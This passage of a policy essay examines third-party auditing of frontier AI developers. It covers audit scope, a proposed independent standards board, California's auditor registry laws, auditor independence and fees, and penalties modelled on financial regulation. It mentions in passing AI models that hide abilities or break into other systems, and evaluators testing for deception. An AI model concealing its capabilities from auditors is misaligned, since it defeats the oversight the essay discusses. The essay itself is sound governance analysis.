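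The accord may have more legal force than its critics suppose, because most of the signatories are listed companies. If one of them falsely tells investors that an independent auditor has examined its controls, the SEC can treat the statement like any other misleading claim. But this would apply only to what the company chooses to say, so a company could limit its risk by saying little.

### Criteria and the proposed standards board

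Wheeler (2026) writes in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves developers "free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight". An auditor can only report on what is in scope. The first layer's controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An auditor could examine all of these without checking a compute ledger or a list of training data. Since each company writes its own minimum standards, one could also pass a much easier audit than another.

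Twelve days before the signing, the law professor Stavros Gadinis had proposed filling this gap with an independent board to write a standard and a corps of auditors to verify that each developer met it. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues that AI companies already have safety policies, review committees and outside testers, but nobody independent checks that they followed their procedures.

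Gadinis prefers a board to a government agency because of *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court decision in June 2026. He argues that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has since answered to the White House, so the president could fire an AI regulator at will. He makes the same objection to a Treasury proposal for a body modelled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, because it would report to a Treasury official.

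His model is the international accounting standards board, which became independent in stages. Accountants' professional bodies founded its predecessor in London in 1973 and ran it themselves for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001, the members of a new board left their jobs at accounting firms and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009, a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but no say over its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

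This history supports having a separate board but weakens the case for doing without the government. The accountants reformed their standard-setting body because the SEC could refuse to accept accounts prepared under that body's rules. An AI standards board would need the backing of an institution with similar power over developers, which in the United States would probably be an agency that answers to the president. Large customers or insurers could supply some of the pressure by refusing to deal with developers that fail an audit, though the largest developers may be hard to refuse.

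Setting up an independent standards board could also take a long time. The accountants took 28 years to get from a club to an independent board, even though they already agreed on basic concepts such as an asset and a debt. An AI board could begin with the parts closest to accounting, such as defining which runs count toward a published compute total or requiring developers to register every evaluation before they see the result. A standard for alignment would be much harder to write, because researchers lack an accepted way to measure it.

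Accountants have begun to sell something narrower. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents. It combines two examinations:

- **SOC 2**, an established type of report in which an accountant examines a company's controls over matters such as security.
- **AIUC-1**, a certification of AI agents that includes technical tests, repeated every quarter.

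Gomez and colleagues cite an interval of about 110 days between major model releases, so quarterly tests would roughly keep up. The result could help a business decide whether to buy an AI agent. But the certification covers a product and the controls around it, so a verifier could not use it to find out how much compute the underlying model's developer used or which books were in the training data.

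### Competence and registration

Even with good criteria, the six companies may have trouble finding qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute was larger, with more than 100 technical staff, but it is a government body and cannot simply take on six commercial clients.

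The EU's code of practice allows for this shortage by requiring signatories to obtain independent evaluations of their riskiest models only if they can find qualified evaluators. This exception is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but it also benefits developers that do not search very hard.

Accounting firms have many more people, but most of them could not tell whether a model was hiding an ability. Desai argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to test controls and evidence, but that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest joint teams, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole conclusion. An accountant might lead the work on compute totals and licensed data and bring in engineers, but it would make more sense for an engineer to lead on evaluations, with accountants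 assisting.

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1405 on 9 September 2026, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as Chapter 178 of that year's statutes. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must create a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and that from that date nobody may carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. The law also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version describes whistleblower protections and limits on staff moving between auditors and the companies they audit.

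The governor signed a companion law, Senate Bill 813, on the same day. The non-profit Fathom sponsored the bill, which provides for "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI models. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* places the law in the state's Government Code, starting at section 8898, and Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the framework as voluntary.

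Gadinis wrote that California had already "registered the inspectors", but the registry may not exist until two years after the accord's signatories have hired their auditors. The laws also define a covered audit as an assessment of controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law, so an audit commissioned only to keep a company's promise to the White House may not qualify.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they would give California its own auditing regime while national and international standards are still developing. OpenAI supported them. The objection is stronger for technical criteria than for basic rules on auditors' conduct. Developers would rather not meet several versions of the same technical criteria, but an auditor who owns shares in a client has the same conflict of interest in every state.

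Illinois has gone further by requiring major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Its governor signed the requirement into law in July 2026 as part of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A developer subject to that law cannot skip the audit to avoid an unwelcome auditor, though it may still be able to look for a more agreeable one.

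### Independence and who pays the auditor

Desai's main objection to the accord is that it requires independent assessments without defining what counts as independent, who is qualified, or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. In her example, a firm helps a developer design its controls, agrees to a narrow audit of them, and then issues a favourable report. Customers could mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system.

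Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter qualifications could shut out some of her competitors. Another commercial auditor similarly argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. Both have an interest in such rules, but their argument seems right, because a developer has little reason to pay for a thorough audit if customers cannot tell it from a superficial one.

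Some rules from finance are difficult to apply to AI. Regulators elsewhere have treated a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of the firm's annual fees. An auditor that worked only for the accord's six signatories, at equal fees, would get about 17 percent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors should also take on other kinds of client. Many experts also own shares in the companies where they used to work. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct stakes in the developer they audit, but let specialists on the team keep theirs if they disclose them.

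A limit on fees as a share of the auditor's revenue would not have prevented auditing's best-known failure. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. The total was about half a percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, though Enron mattered far more to the Houston office that handled the account. Enron hid debts in partnerships that it left out of its accounts, which Andersen approved, and the company collapsed in 2001. Congress responded with Sarbanes-Oxley, which created the PCAOB, banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and moved the choice of auditor from management to the audit committee.

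However, the company still pays the auditor. Another industry provides unusually good evidence on whether this matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories have to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Half of the factories in the experiment continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had some measurements repeated. The randomly assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

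The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect came from the source of payment. Smoke measurements are also much easier to repeat than judgements about a model's alignment. The same design would probably work quite well for claims that someone else can check, such as GPU-hours or a benchmark score.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, business customers, and a fund that a regulator or industry body finances with a levy. A levy of 0.1 percent on Anthropic's compute expense for the first nine months of 2026 would have raised about $19 million, enough for several years of AAL-3 audits at the cost they estimate. An insurer has a direct reason to want an accurate report, because it pays if the auditor misses a serious problem. That incentive applies to ordinary losses, such as when an agent deletes a customer's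 files. Insurers would have less reason to pay for a search for rare and extreme risks, because none has enough capital to cover a catastrophe.

### Penalties for false claims

The European Commission has the broadest powers over AI developers' records. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Their access may extend to the source code. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order the provider to withdraw the model.

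The fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover also applies to a provider that gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even through negligence. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million if the Commission asked for a complete list of training runs and the company left some out. The company, not the executive who approved the list, would pay the fine.

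California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. As Gadinis notes, the largest developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or their compliance with their own frameworks, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

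SB 53 does not require an outside audit, so the attorney general would probably learn of a false statement from a whistleblower or an accident. The law also covers only some of developers' claims. A developer would not normally violate it by exaggerating coding scores, but could by falsely stating that it had run all the dangerous-capability tests in its framework. A complete register of evaluations would be the obvious evidence of which tests it had run.

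In the United States, the SEC has the most experience with false claims about AI. It can act against anyone who misleads investors, including private companies that raise money.

| Case | What the SEC alleged | Outcome or status |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia and Global Predictions, investment advisers, 2024 | Both misrepresented how they used AI. Delphia claimed to use clients' data in its models and did not | Settled for $225,000 and $175,000 |
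| Presto Automation, a listed restaurant technology company, 2025 | It claimed that its system for taking drive-through orders removed the need for staff, when most orders needed human help | Settled without a fine |
| Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, 2025 | He raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases, which contract workers did by hand | SEC lawsuit and separate criminal charges |

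Investigators could test these claims against ordinary business records. For example, Nate's payments to contract workers would conflict with its claim of automation. A developer that understated its training compute by half, or published the best of 27 test results, would be harder to catch, because its accounts could look the same either way. The SEC would also have to show that the false figure mattered to investors, who may care much less about training compute than regulators do.

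### Penalties for careless auditors

Auditors need a reason to be careful too. The PCAOB inspects a selection of audits each year and reports how many had a serious deficiency, meaning the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Across all firms inspected, the rate rose from 34 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023, then fell to 39 percent in 2024. The four largest US firms did better, at 26 percent in 2023 and 20 percent in 2024.

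These rates do not mean that a fifth or more of audited accounts are wrong. The auditor may have reached the right conclusion with too little evidence, and the average audit is probably better than those inspected, because the PCAOB deliberately selects many that it considers risky. But the inspected firms had long-established standards, licensed staff, and advance knowledge that inspectors might come. Auditors of AI developers have none of these yet, so their early work is unlikely to be more reliable.

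Inspection seems to improve audits. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that let the PCAOB inspect them with those in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more material weaknesses in controls. The two groups of countries may differ in other ways, but auditors seem unlikely to give paying clients more bad news without some outside pressure.

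Regulators can also remove an auditor from the market. In 2024, the SEC permanently barred the firm BF Borgers, whose deficient work had gone into more than 1,500 company filings, and the firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million. The case supports both sides of the argument about borrowing from finance, because a regulator eventually had the records and authority to stop a careless auditor, but only after its work had affected hundreds of companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could examine auditors' work and revoke their accreditation.

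Private lawsuits are a less certain deterrent. Investors who lose money on newly issued shares can sue the auditor if the audited accounts in the prospectus were materially false, unless the auditor shows that it investigated reasonably. Outside such statutes, courts have been reluctant to let people other than the auditor's client sue for negligence. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a New York court ruled that a lender who had relied on a negligent audit could not recover its losses on that ground, because auditors would otherwise face unlimited liability to unknown readers. Someone harmed by an AI model could face the same obstacle in suing an evaluator that had wrongly approved the developer's safeguards.

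Legislators could change this, but unlimited liability would drive away evaluators with a few dozen employees and leave the work to firms with large legal budgets. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. This protection would be hard to apply until someone writes those practices down. Having the lead auditor personally sign the report would be simpler, and research cited in their paper found that this improves financial audits.
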